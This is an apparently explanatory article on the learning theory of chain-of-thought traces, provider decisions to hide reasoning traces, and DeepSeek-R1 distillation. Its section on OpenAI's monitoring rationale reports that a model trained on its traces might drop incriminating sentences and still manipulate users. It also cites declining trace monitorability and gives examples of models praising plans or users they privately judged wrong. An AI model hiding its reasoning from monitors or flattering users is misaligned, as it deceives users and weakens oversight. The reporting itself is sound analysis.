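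A single voting rule can therefore carry out any polynomial-time computation, and linear programming can still learn the rule from traces. The proof that the rule is hard to learn from answers alone now requires only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them, so the assumption is about as safe as any in the field.

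The gap remains when the examples aren't random. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied a learner that must predict each answer before seeing it, while an opponent picks the prompts. If the learner sees the full trace after each prediction, a fast algorithm makes at most about *d*² log *d* mistakes, however many prompts it gets. If the learner sees only the answers, then under the same assumption about circuits, no fast algorithm can keep the number of mistakes polynomial.

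### A customer who chooses the prompts

Someone who buys access to a model can choose the prompts they expect to learn most from, rather than relying on random ones. The argument from public-key encryption doesn't cover this case. It assumes that the outsider can only encrypt messages, but a customer who chooses prompts is like an attacker who can have any message decrypted. Some encryption schemes are secure against the first kind of attacker but not the second.

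Pseudorandom functions fill this gap. A secret key selects one function from a large family, and without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish that function from one whose values came from coin tosses, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. An efficient learner that could query many values and then predict a new one better than chance would distinguish the two, because it could not predict coin tosses. Pseudorandom functions therefore cannot be learned efficiently, even with chosen prompts.

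According to a survey by Servedio (2025), *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, Naor and Reingold proved that fairly shallow circuits, with five layers of majority votes, can compute such functions if certain large numbers are hard to factor. These numbers are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as in 21 = 3 × 7. Learning the functions is hard even when the test inputs are uniformly random, so the difficulty doesn't depend on choosing unusual inputs.

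*Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proves a converse result for learners that choose their inputs and need only be somewhat faster than brute force. Such a learner exists for a class of circuits exactly when the class contains no pseudorandom functions of the strongest kind. For circuits, then, choosing the prompts helps only if the class is too weak to compute such functions.

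These results carry over to iterated thresholds as long as the teacher answers only prompts in the padded format, which let the customer choose only the circuit's input. The construction doesn't control what the rule does with other strings, and the proof doesn't rule out that the teacher's answers to them could reveal the rule's weights.

### A rule that can run any program

A voting rule on the last *d* bits can't use anything written earlier, so a computation that needs more memory needs a larger *d*. A larger *d* gives the rule more weights, so the learner needs more examples. Joshi and colleagues wanted a family in which the number of examples depends on the program's length, not on its memory use or running time. They based it on the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

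A Turing machine has a tape of cells and a head that stands over one cell at a time. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head and looks up that symbol and its current state in a table, which is its program. The table gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. A machine with 20 states and three symbols (0, 1 and blank) has 60 entries with 120 possible values each, so a little over 400 bits describe it completely, however long it runs.

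In the construction by Joshi and colleagues, each token records the new state, the symbol written and the move for one step. The next token depends on the current state, which is in the last token, and the symbol under the head, which may be recorded anywhere in the text. To find that symbol, the rule has to add up all the moves to get the head's position, then find the latest token that records a symbol written in that cell. For example, if the last three tokens record 1, 0 and 1 written in cells 1, 2 and 3, and the head then moves left, it is over cell 2, where the latest symbol is 0.

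Attention in a transformer can do both. It compares a query from the current position with a key attached to each earlier token, and retrieves the value attached to the best match. Here the query is the head's current cell, the key is the cell in which an earlier token wrote, and the value is the symbol it wrote. A small bonus for recent tokens selects the latest match. To add up the moves, attention can weight every token equally to get the average move, which the next part of the network multiplies by the number of tokens. Earlier work had already shown that a transformer could simulate a Turing machine. Joshi and colleagues arrived at attention by looking for a rule that could run any program and be easy to learn from traces.

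Learning from these traces is easy because each token gives one entry of the table. The learner works out the state and the symbol before each step, then copies the token into that entry. Entries that never come up in training will rarely matter for new prompts of the same kind. A learner that sees only the answers still needs few examples, because there are few short programs to distinguish. But finding the right program is intractable in general, since a short program can compute a pseudorandom function.

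### From the theorem to commercial models

Under the theorem's assumptions, hiding a trace can make a teacher impossible to imitate in practice. Real models and copiers don't fit those assumptions, so the theorem doesn't prove that hiding protects any particular model.

The hardness result is a worst-case result. It requires only that some rules in the family be hard, and the proof uses rules with a cryptographic secret built into their weights. Other rules in the family are easy. For example, Doron-Arad and colleagues describe rules whose first token is an ordinary vote and whose later tokens all repeat it. The trace is then the answer repeated *T* times, so showing it adds no information. Commercial models answer questions about mathematics, programming and law, and the theory does not show that these are among the hard cases.

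Learning from traces is also hard in the worst case when the rule is a transformer, because no efficient method can fit every transformer to its outputs. But *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* notes that researchers believe next-token training is easy in practice when the traces are detailed and consistent. So the positive result for learning from traces holds up outside the theory better than the hardness results do.

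Other assumptions make visible traces look more useful than they are. In the theory, the teacher's rule is always one of the student's candidates, so some student can reproduce every token. Magen and colleagues came close to meeting this assumption in an experiment with a small image classifier. They trained a single artificial neuron, applied repeatedly, on the outputs of the classifier's units, without access to the classifier's weights. The neuron's predictions matched the classifier's on about 99% of test images. But those traces exposed every unit in the network, while a language model's trace contains only text, so the student has to imitate all the computation inside the layers between one token and the next.

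A student much smaller than its teacher may be unable to do that. Doron-Arad and colleagues point out that one candidate rule might then give excellent answers even though every candidate, including that one, reproduces the traces badly. A student trained to match the traces could miss that rule. Joshi and colleagues leave open how the theory should handle a teacher outside the student's family. This uncertainty favours the provider, because a copier who obtains the traces may still not get their full benefit.

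The theory also assumes that all the traces come from one rule. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* considers two iterated threshold rules that give the same answers but write different steps, with each rule supplying the traces for some of the prompts. Learning can then be intractable under cryptographic assumptions, even if every trace is correct and labelled with its source. The learner can fit a rule to each source, but it can't tell which fitted rule to trust on a new prompt. A copier who pools traces from several models could face this problem, unless they can send prompts of their choice to every source, in which case the paper gives an efficient learning algorithm.

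Real models also choose their tokens partly at random, which can make answers much less informative. Doron-Arad and colleagues compare two teachers that produce each new bit by either repeating or flipping the last one. One flips it a quarter of the time and the other three quarters of the time. Counting the flips in a single trace of 21 tokens tells the teachers apart with about 99% reliability. But the answer is only the final bit, where the random flips almost cancel out. Its probability of being 1 differs from one half by less than one in four million, so telling the teachers apart from their answers would take trillions of examples.

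This hardly matters to someone who only wants to match the answers, because tossing a coin does almost as well as either teacher. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves more generally that, ignoring computing time, hiding the trace multiplies the number of examples needed to predict the probabilities of the teacher's answers by at most a factor proportional to *T*/ε. Randomness can therefore hide a teacher's method very well, but it hides the answers much less.

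The answer in the theorem is a single bit, whereas a commercial model may return a page of mathematics or a working program. The extra length alone would not help someone copying the model, since a pseudorandom function with a thousand output bits is as hard to learn as one with a single bit. But a written solution usually contains intermediate results, which are part of what hiding the trace was meant to conceal. A customer can also ask for these results directly. For example, to learn how a model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, a customer can ask for the remainder when 1071 is divided by 462, then ask about the next step in another question. This works only if the customer can guess the steps, which for many problems isn't difficult.

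In practice, the hardness theorem's most important assumption is that the student starts out knowing only the family of candidate rules. Prior knowledge is no help against a pseudorandom function, because its key is an arbitrary string that appears nowhere else. But the methods a model uses to solve equations or find bugs are not arbitrary, and many are in textbooks and on public websites. A student trained on that material can propose its own steps and check whether they lead to the teacher's answers. Joshi and colleagues leave open the related question of how much a learner can do with a few full traces and many answers without traces. A copier is often in this position, which the hardness theorem does not cover. Hiding the trace should therefore protect a provider best when the teacher's method is new and the student has no other way to find it.

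## How many examples a learner needs with and without the trace

The cryptographic hardness of iterated thresholds concerns computing time. A learner with unlimited computing power is limited only by the number of examples it needs, which traces might reduce. Joshi and colleagues gave the first bounds on this number in 2025, and several papers in 2026 settled most of the questions they left open.

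Unless stated otherwise, the setting is the same as before, with one fixed rule and random prompts.

### Counting the rules that still fit

Suppose the family contains *N* rules. A rule that gives wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of prompts fits *m* random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is less than e^(−ε*m*). The chance that any rule is this bad and still fits is therefore at most *N*e^(−ε*m*), which falls to δ once *m* reaches (ln *N* + ln 1/δ)/ε. This number doesn't depend on the trace length *T*, because running the rules for longer doesn't add rules to the family. For the 20-state Turing machines, which take a little over 400 bits to describe, the formula gives about 29,000 examples for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence.

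Infinite families need a different count, based on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination of 0s and 1s. For example, suppose each rule outputs 1 for every number above some cutoff. These rules can give a single number either label, but no cutoff gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. There are infinitely many cutoffs, but they produce only *n* + 1 patterns of labels on *n* numbers. Sauer's lemma shows that any family with VC dimension *D* produces at most (e*n*/*D*)^*D* patterns on *n* ≥ *D* inputs, and the number of patterns can then replace *N*.

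The trace changes how many inputs the learner has to consider. With *m* full traces, it checks each rule on *mT* known strings, each made up of a prompt and the tokens written so far. The logarithm of the number of output patterns on these strings is about *D* log(*mT*/*D*), so the number of examples needed grows at most like *D* log *T*. Without the traces, each prompt could have continued in about 2^*T* ways, and the answers may depend on what the rule does with any of the resulting strings. Taking the logarithm turns 2^*T* into *T*, so this bound grows like *D* times *T*.

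### One bit per answer

Joshi and colleagues prove that some families need as many examples as the second count. For every *D* and *T*, there is a family of VC dimension *D* and a distribution of prompts for which fewer than *DT*/2 answers are too few. With so few answers, any learner will, for some rule in the family, be wrong on at least a quarter of new prompts with probability at least 0.8.

Hanneke and colleagues describe a simple family of this kind, whose VC dimension is only 1. Each rule has a secret, infinitely long string of bits. If the text so far matches the start of the secret string, the rule outputs the string's next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0.

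Suppose *T* is 10,000 and the secret string starts with 10,000 zeros, followed by random bits. The prompts are strings of 1 to 10,000 zeros, all equally likely. Given 7,000 zeros, the rule writes the remaining 3,000 zeros and then the first 7,000 random bits. The answer is the last of these bits, which doesn't help predict the answer to any other prompt. A learner that sees only answers therefore needs about 39,000 examples, many of them repeats, to reduce its error to 1%.

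The trace contains the answers to all prompts of up to 7,000 zeros. After 49 traces, a new prompt is longer than all the earlier ones at most 2% of the time. The learner can guess the answers to these longer prompts correctly half of the time, so its average error is at most 1%.

Other families fall between these extremes. Hanneke and colleagues obtain them by fixing most of the secret bits at zero. If only positions 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on (each a square plus one) may hold a 1, then any 10,000 consecutive positions contain at most 100 free bits, so the VC dimension for learning from answers falls from 10,000 to 100. They prove that almost any growth rate in *T* is possible, from constant to linear. If a rate *r* never decreases and *r*(*T*₁ + *T*₂) never exceeds *r*(*T*₁) + *r*(*T*₂), then some family has an answers-only VC dimension between *r*(*T*) and 2*r*(*T*).

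They also prove that no single number, computed from a family the way VC dimension is, can both show whether the family's growth is slower than linear and bound that growth. We therefore can't work out how many answers a learner needs to imitate a teacher just from knowing that the teacher's next-token rule is simple.

### Removing the length of the trace

In April 2026, Hanneke and colleagues removed even the factor of log *T* for learning with traces, proving that the number of traces needed does not depend on *T* for any family of finite VC dimension. Their learner selects a few traces from which it can rebuild a predictor that fits all the others. A predictor built from so few examples is unlikely to fit the rest by luck. Their bound has an extra factor, the dual VC dimension, which can be as large as 2^(*D*+1). The result requires a finite VC dimension, because some families of infinite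 VC dimension need no examples when *T* is even but cannot be learned when *T* is odd, even from traces.

In July, Li (2026) removed the extra factor in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*. For binary tokens, a number of traces proportional to (*D* + log 1/δ)/ε is enough for the learner to reproduce the whole trace on new prompts, not just the answer. No method can do better in general, because a trace of one token is an ordinary learning problem that already needs this many examples. The theorem also covers larger vocabularies, with a related dimension in place of *D*, and traces of varying length, as long as every rule eventually stops. But the learner is impractical because, for each new prompt, it has to build a graph of all the traces that the family could produce for the training prompts and the new one.

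In November, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the same rate for binary tokens with a much simpler method. For larger vocabularies, their rate is within a factor of the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The learner draws random samples from its traces, fits one rule to each sample and predicts every token by a vote among the rules. About log₂(2*T*/δ) rules are enough, which is 21 for traces of 10,000 tokens and 99% confidence.

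The vote helps because a single rule has many chances to make a mistake over a long trace. Li showed that for some families, a rule that fits all the training traces can have an error that grows with log *T*. In a vote, only a majority of the rules has to be right at each step, and different rules can be wrong at different steps. The trace length then affects how many rules the learner has to fit, but not how many traces it needs. For linear thresholds, each fit is a linear program, so the method is fast.

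### Linear thresholds: *d* against *d*²

For a weighted vote on the last *d* bits, Joshi and colleagues gave two upper bounds on the number of examples needed to learn from answers. One is *d* times *T*, and the other is *d*², because there are at most about 2^(*d*²) different voting rules on *d* bits. With *d* = 1,000 and *T* = 10,000, the smaller bound is about 1,000,000 examples, leaving aside constants and the required accuracy. Their upper bound for learning from traces, *d* log₂ *T*, is about 13,000. They did not know whether learning from answers actually requires more examples than learning from traces.

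Hanneke and colleagues lowered the figure from 13,000 to about 1,000. Among the voting rules that fit the data, the one with the widest margin depends on at most *d* + 1 of the training traces.

Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions*, proved in October that when *T* is at least *d*², the VC dimension for learning from answers is at least *d*²/3024². For traces this long, learning from answers alone therefore needs a number of examples proportional to *d*², while learning from traces needs a number proportional to *d*.

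The proof encodes many bits in each weight. For example, a weight of 13, which is 1101 in binary, holds four bits. The rule can extract them through comparisons with 8, 4, 2 and 1, as in the parity trace that counts in binary. The construction has *m* such weights with *m* digits each, where *m* is proportional to *d*, and each prompt asks for one digit of one weight. The answer reveals only that digit, while the trace reveals every digit of the weight, so *m* well-chosen traces reveal all *m*² digits.

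The theorem proves how the gap grows, but its constant is too small to confirm the figures for *d* = 1,000. In that case, *T* is far below *d*², and the formula gives a lower bound of about 0.1 examples.

The same paper considers rules that choose each token at random, with a probability that depends on the weighted sum. The VC dimension for predicting the more likely answer can then be exponential in *d*. But the proof allows extremely long traces, and one answer is only slightly more likely than the other, so a coin toss does almost as well, as with the two bit-flipping teachers.

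### Counting mistakes instead of examples

The gap for linear thresholds disappears in the online setting, where an opponent chooses the prompts and Doron-Arad and colleagues count mistakes rather than examples. The relevant measure is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes the best learner makes against the worst opponent when predicting single tokens. It is at least as large as the VC dimension and can be infinite even when the VC dimension is 1. This happens for cutoffs on the real line, where the opponent can keep asking about a point between the largest number known to give 0 and the smallest known to give 1.

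If the Littlestone dimension is finite, a learner that sees the traces makes at most that many mistakes, however long the traces are. The learner keeps all the rules that fit so far and predicts the trace whose rules have the largest Littlestone dimension. At most one trace can leave the dimension unchanged, so every mistake lowers it by at least one. Without traces, the number of mistakes grows at most as fast as log *T*, and again almost every rate from constant up to this limit occurs in some family.

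For linear thresholds, the best learner makes on the order of *d*² mistakes with or without traces. The lower bound comes from rules whose traces only repeat the answer. In this setting, traces save computing time but reduce the number of mistakes by at most a constant factor.

### What a particular trace is worth

These bounds describe whole families and their worst prompts. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures how much the traces help for a given teacher and distribution of prompts. For two rules, the CoT information is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that both produce the same trace and the same answer on a random prompt.

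The information for a whole family is the smallest value found by comparing the teacher with each rule whose answers differ from the teacher's on more than a fraction ε of prompts. In a family of *N* rules, the number of traces needed is at most (ln *N* + ln 1/δ) divided by this information. The bound for answers alone divides by ε instead. The information is never less than ε, so traces cannot raise the number of examples needed as long as the teacher's rule is in the family.

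Leap years are a simple example. In the Julian calendar, every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. The Gregorian calendar makes an exception for years divisible by 100 but not by 400. The two rules give different answers in only 3 years out of every 400, so a learner trying to tell which rule the teacher uses may need many examples before it sees one that distinguishes them. The table shows what happens when a teacher using the Gregorian rule also writes down its test for divisibility by 100.

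| When the trace shows the test | Years that separate the rules | CoT information | Random examples for a 95% chance of separating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 in 400 | 0.0075 | 398 |
| Only for years divisible by 4 | 100 in 400 | 0.29 | 11 |
| For every year | 400 in 400 | Infinite | 1 |

Even a long trace may not reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a teacher uses one of two calendars and explains its answers in either English or French, but never mentions the test on which the calendars differ. The first explanation reveals the language, but the learner still needs as many examples as before to tell which calendar the teacher uses. A trace helps when rules that give different answers on only a few prompts lead to different steps on many.

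Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of traces needed. If the learner has fewer than ln(1/δ) divided by the CoT information, then with probability at least δ, a rule with error at least ε still fits everything the learner has seen.

One test of the measure used finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a fixed set of states. The answer is whether the machine ends in a particular state, and the trace lists the states it visits. For strings of ten symbols, the measure predicted that a learner would need about 600 times fewer examples with traces, and in simulations the reduction was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. For linear thresholds with eight weights and 16 steps, the predicted reduction was sixfold and the observed reduction was about fivefold.

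For the automata, the first few states of a trace were enough to bring the CoT information close to its full value, and later states added less and less. In this case, a provider that showed only the start of each trace would still have given learners most of the benefit.

Traces can still mislead a student whose family of rules doesn't contain the teacher. *CoT Information* gives an extreme example in which no rule in the family can reproduce any trace, so fitting the traces guarantees nothing, although fitting the answers alone would work.

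### Buying more answers

A copier with too few examples can buy more answers, if the provider will sell them. For the secret strings, hiding the trace multiplies the number of answers needed by up to about *T*, which could make copying very expensive when traces run to tens of thousands of tokens. More computing can't replace the missing answers, because the bits they contain appear nowhere else. For linear thresholds with long traces, the factor is proportional to *d*. Learning a short program takes few answers, so hiding the trace protects it mainly by making it hard to find.

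For iterated thresholds, a number of answers proportional to *d*² contains enough information to predict the rest. But under the cryptographic assumption, no fast algorithm can extract that information, even from far more answers.

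## OpenAI's o1 and the decision to hide reasoning

In learning theory, the definition of the problem specifies whether the learner sees the trace, but with a commercial model the provider decides. OpenAI chose to hide the trace when it released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. Google and Anthropic later made the same choice.

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how large-scale RL taught o1 to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when it got stuck. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest US high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, GPT-4o, solved 9% of the problems on a single attempt, o1-preview solved 45% and the finished o1 solved 74%. o1's accuracy also rose with the time it spent thinking, so much of what was new about the model was in its reasoning trace.

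The announcement included o1-preview's chain of thought for several difficult problems, but customers could not see it for their own problems. ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary. Developers using the API did not get even the summary, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (Asimov's Addendum). The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), published on the day of the release, that they still paid for every hidden token. OpenAI advised them to allow for about 25,000 of these tokens on suitable prompts.

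### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI named monitoring, user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding o1's reasoning, but explained only monitoring in detail. The company's staff can read the trace for signs that the model is, for example, manipulating a user. This works only if the trace is readable and reflects what the model is doing. If OpenAI trained the model to produce traces that follow its policies or please readers, the model might learn to leave out the incriminating sentences and manipulate the user anyway. OpenAI therefore decided against such training. But without it, the trace may contain text that the company would never allow in an answer, so OpenAI didn't want users to see it.

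Showing the trace to customers could also create pressure to train it. Suppose a model writes in its trace that a customer's business plan is hopeless, then praises the plan in its answer. Customers who can read the trace will complain, and the quickest remedy is to train the model to stop writing such criticism there. Asimov's Addendum counts this pressure among OpenAI's main incentives for hiding the trace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a related argument in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). According to 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！*, a Chinese news report on the essay, he reasons that if training rewards only the results and leaves the trace unsupervised, the model has no direct incentive to hide its aims there.

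OpenAI did go on to monitor traces, which it lists as one of several layers of defence in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. But hiding traces from customers has not been enough to keep the traces informative. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that monitoring might be fragile, and Mowshowitz (2026), summarising Pachocki's essay, lists its declining effectiveness among the main points. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in readable text. If they are right, the trace has become less useful to OpenAI's monitors, and probably to anyone trying to copy the model.

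OpenAI did not elaborate on user experience, but raw traces can be very hard to read. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, says DeepSeek's R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. He compares a summary to a lesson, since a teacher may solve a new problem with many false starts and then explain the solution in whatever way helps the students most.

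The announcement's only reference to competition is the phrase "competitive advantage", which Willison took to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers to train models on reasoning it had paid to develop. OpenAI needed a large RL programme to produce these traces, but a rival who could read them might get much of the benefit from ordinary fine-tuning. The Frontier Model Forum calls traces a prime target for copiers.

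OpenAI now also presents copying as a safety problem. It argues that a copy may gain the original's ability to find software vulnerabilities or assist with biology but lack its safeguards, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This is a stronger case for secrecy than OpenAI made in 2024, when it mentioned only its own advantage.

OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it taught o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. That helps customers, but it also gives anyone trying to copy the model some of its intermediate results.

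### What other developers showed and withdrew

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which showed its full reasoning trace. Within weeks, OpenAI began to show more of its own models' reasoning. *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) connects this change with R1's release. According to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), users had previously seen only a high-level overview, which gave developers little help in adjusting their prompts.

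The fuller version, which OpenAI introduced for o3-mini on 6 February 2025, was still a summary. According to a spokesperson in the TechCrunch article *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025), the model reviewed its raw trace, removed unsafe content and simplified complex ideas. The article adds that the earlier summaries had sometimes been wrong.

Google, by contrast, began to hide reasoning it had made visible. For a time, it showed the raw traces of its Gemini models in AI Studio, its website for developers, although it had already removed them from the API. On 20 May 2025, the first day of its annual conference, it replaced them with summaries. API users, who had been getting no reasoning text, now got the summaries, but AI Studio users lost the full traces and protested in *Massive Regression*, a long thread on Google's developer forum.

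Anthropic made a similar change in the same week. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full reasoning. The Claude 4 models, released on 22 May, returned a summary. The company gave "preventing misuse" as the reason in *Extended thinking*, its guide for developers. Customers who needed the full text could ask Anthropic's sales team. In April 2026, the company went further with Claude Mythos Preview, which returned no reasoning text by default, according to *Building with extended thinking*.

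By late 2026, none of the three companies offered raw traces as a standard option on its hosted reasoning models. The table shows what developers can get through each company's API.

| Provider | Reasoning text by default | Reasoning text on request | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Summary | The customer may have to verify its organisation first |
| Google | None | Summary | Available on free and paid plans |
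| Anthropic, newer models | None | Summary | Several models may refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer |

OpenAI's entry comes from its guide *Reasoning models*, as of June 2026. 日本時事新聞 reported in November that the company still showed only summaries. Google and Anthropic describe their practices in their own guides. All three companies charge for the full trace and can return it in encrypted form.

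OpenAI's o3 model sometimes left out even the summary of its reasoning, particularly when a request also gave the model tools to use. A reply on the company's behalf confirmed this in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

### What hiding costs users and researchers

Developers read traces to find out why a model went wrong. One participant in the *Massive Regression* thread checked how Gemini restated a request and, if it had misunderstood, corrected the prompt before trying again. The same person used traces to decide when thousands of tokens of old reasoning had become a distraction and should be deleted. Others valued traces that were franker than the answer. One recalled the kind of trace in which Gemini wrote that the user was clearly wrong but that it would stay polite and praise them. These users found such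 text especially useful because the answer left it out, though OpenAI had been reluctant to show it.

The loss matters more for agents, models that carry out long series of actions on their own. O'Shei (2026) argues in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the trace often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A developer who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it does something destructive.

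Customers also pay for the hidden reasoning, though they can't verify how many tokens it used. In a sample response in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so hidden text accounts for about 86% of the output charge.

In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report when their models did less of their reasoning in readable text. Pachocki was a co-author, according to Constantin. Outside researchers who see only summaries of the reasoning cannot measure such a change directly, so they depend on what the company reports.

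Keeping traces hidden also requires measures that inconvenience honest customers. People trying to extract hidden traces edit conversations, but so does ordinary software, which often shortens or rewrites earlier messages in long conversations to save space. In *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic explains that some of its models now return an error if the conversation before an encrypted trace has changed, unless the developer lets the system discard the trace. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models discard it automatically. Without the trace, the model may have to redo its earlier reasoning, which takes more tokens and time and, according to 日本時事新聞, can make the answer worse.

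Both companies also use automatic filters to block extraction attempts. Anthropic reports that its filters block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests and acknowledges that it charges for blocked requests. OpenAI gives no error rate in its November 2026 account of its defences.

### How providers and sceptics reply

Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, defended the Gemini change in the forum thread. He wrote that very few people read the traces in the Gemini app and that the change was "purely cosmetic", because the model still reasoned in full before answering. This addresses the concern that summaries had made Gemini less capable, but it doesn't help users who used the traces to correct the model's mistakes.

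Google largely conceded the developers' point. Another reply from the company acknowledged that the summaries lacked the depth needed for debugging. Kilpatrick called restoring raw traces to AI Studio "something we can explore" and thought they might eventually become a "critical requirement" for all AI systems. In September 2026, the API still offered only summaries, according to Google's guide.

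Kambhampati doubts that the raw trace explains much. Developers often train reasoning models with RL that checks only the final result, so the training doesn't require the written steps to show accurately how the model reached its answer. He also points to experiments in which models trained on false traces with correct answers learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully selected traces.

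If he is right, outsiders lose less when a provider hides the trace, but OpenAI's argument for monitoring is also weaker, because monitors need an informative trace. An incomplete trace can still be useful. A developer can use it to see that a model has misread a date, for example, even if much of the other reasoning happens inside the network. And in the multiplication experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the model used a planted carry digit in its calculation, so at least some written steps affect the answer.

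Providers also point out that traces can contain private or hazardous material. Anthropic encrypts them partly so that someone who obtains a shared or leaked conversation cannot read the reasoning in it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* warns that extracting a trace can expose information withheld from the answer. For example, a model might work through part of a dangerous laboratory method before refusing.

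These are good reasons to withhold some passages, but they don't justify hiding a trace about the greatest common divisor of two numbers. OpenAI's work on o3-mini suggests a more selective approach, since the company removed unsafe content before showing a simplified version of the trace. But a filter has to work reliably on tens of thousands of tokens, and a single missed passage could cause harm.

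### Hiding a trace and leaving it untrained

OpenAI's argument for monitoring combines a decision about what to show users with a decision about how to train the model. A company can hide a trace and still train it to look harmless, which would make the trace less useful to the company's own monitors and would be hard for outsiders to discover. It can also refuse to train the model in response to readers' complaints even if it publishes the trace. Hiding the trace makes it easier to refuse but doesn't guarantee that the company will.

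Having a separate model write the summary also helps keep the two decisions apart. Anthropic never gives the reasoning model the summary, so the company can make the summary polite and readable without changing the trace. It could do this even if it also offered the raw trace to customers who wanted it.

A company could also show its traces to a few outside auditors and still use them for monitoring, because so small a group would put little pressure on it to tidy them up. Concern about copying is a stronger reason to refuse general access, because any customer might be collecting training data. Anthropic gives the same reason for rejecting edited conversations. OpenAI's 2024 post emphasised monitoring most, but the restrictions providers have added since are easier to explain as defences against copying.

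### What open-weight models make visible

A provider can hide traces only if it runs the model on its own computers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs them also runs the loop that generates the text, so they can save every token of the trace. The developer could distribute software that encrypts the trace, but the software would need the key to continue the reasoning, so the user would have it too.

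This applies to OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss. Participants in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, another thread on OpenAI's developer forum, point out that gpt-oss gives full access to its reasoning, while the company's hosted models provide summaries. Open models can also attract customers who need to see the reasoning steps. VentureBeat named DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as alternatives to Gemini, and one participant in the Google thread wrote that R1 had become more valuable to them than Gemini.

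A copier who can't see a closed model's reasoning traces can collect traces from an open model instead. Suppose a closed model solves 80 out of 100 hard problems, and the best open model solves 70 of those 80. The copier can get successful traces for those 70 from the open model, so hiding the closed model's traces protects only the other ten. The copier may be able to get traces for some of those ten too. If the open model solves one of them once in 50 attempts, the copier can use the closed model's answer to identify the successful attempt.

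The closed model's traces might still be better for training on the other 70 problems, perhaps because they are clearer or use more general methods. But the copier no longer needs them to get a worked solution. Hiding the traces therefore protects any advantage the closed model has over the best open one, either in what it can do or in how useful its traces are for training.

This lead can shrink quickly. 日本時事新聞 reports that GLM-5.3, an open model from China, more than doubled its predecessor's ability to produce attack code in an evaluation by Japan's AI Safety Institute. When an open model catches up on a task, imitators can read its reasoning traces that solve the task, even if every closed provider hides its own.

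## The DeepSeek-R1 distillations

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 along with six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on reasoning traces from R1's development. Three of them beat o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's o1, on a hard mathematics exam. DeepSeek also trained one of the same base models by RL, so its results let us compare learning from a teacher's traces with learning from checks on the model's own answers.

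### The training set

DeepSeek collected the traces partway through R1's training, as its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains. By then it had used RL to train its 671-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on problems with checkable answers. It gave this unfinished version of R1 a large collection of problems, sampled several responses to each and kept only the correct ones. A program checked some answers by rule, and DeepSeek used its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare others with a reference answer. It then removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained, each with a problem, a full trace and a written solution.

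DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks, some of them from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. The complete set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Mathematics and programming made up three quarters of the examples and more than nine tenths of the tokens.

The students were four Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta, all open-weight. DeepSeek fine-tuned each of them on the whole set two or three times, with 64 examples per update, for a total of between 25,000 and 38,000 updates. It used no RL on the students because it wanted to show what distillation could do by itself.

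### How the students scored

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt, averaged over repeated attempts. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming-contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 39.6 |
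| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 53.1 |
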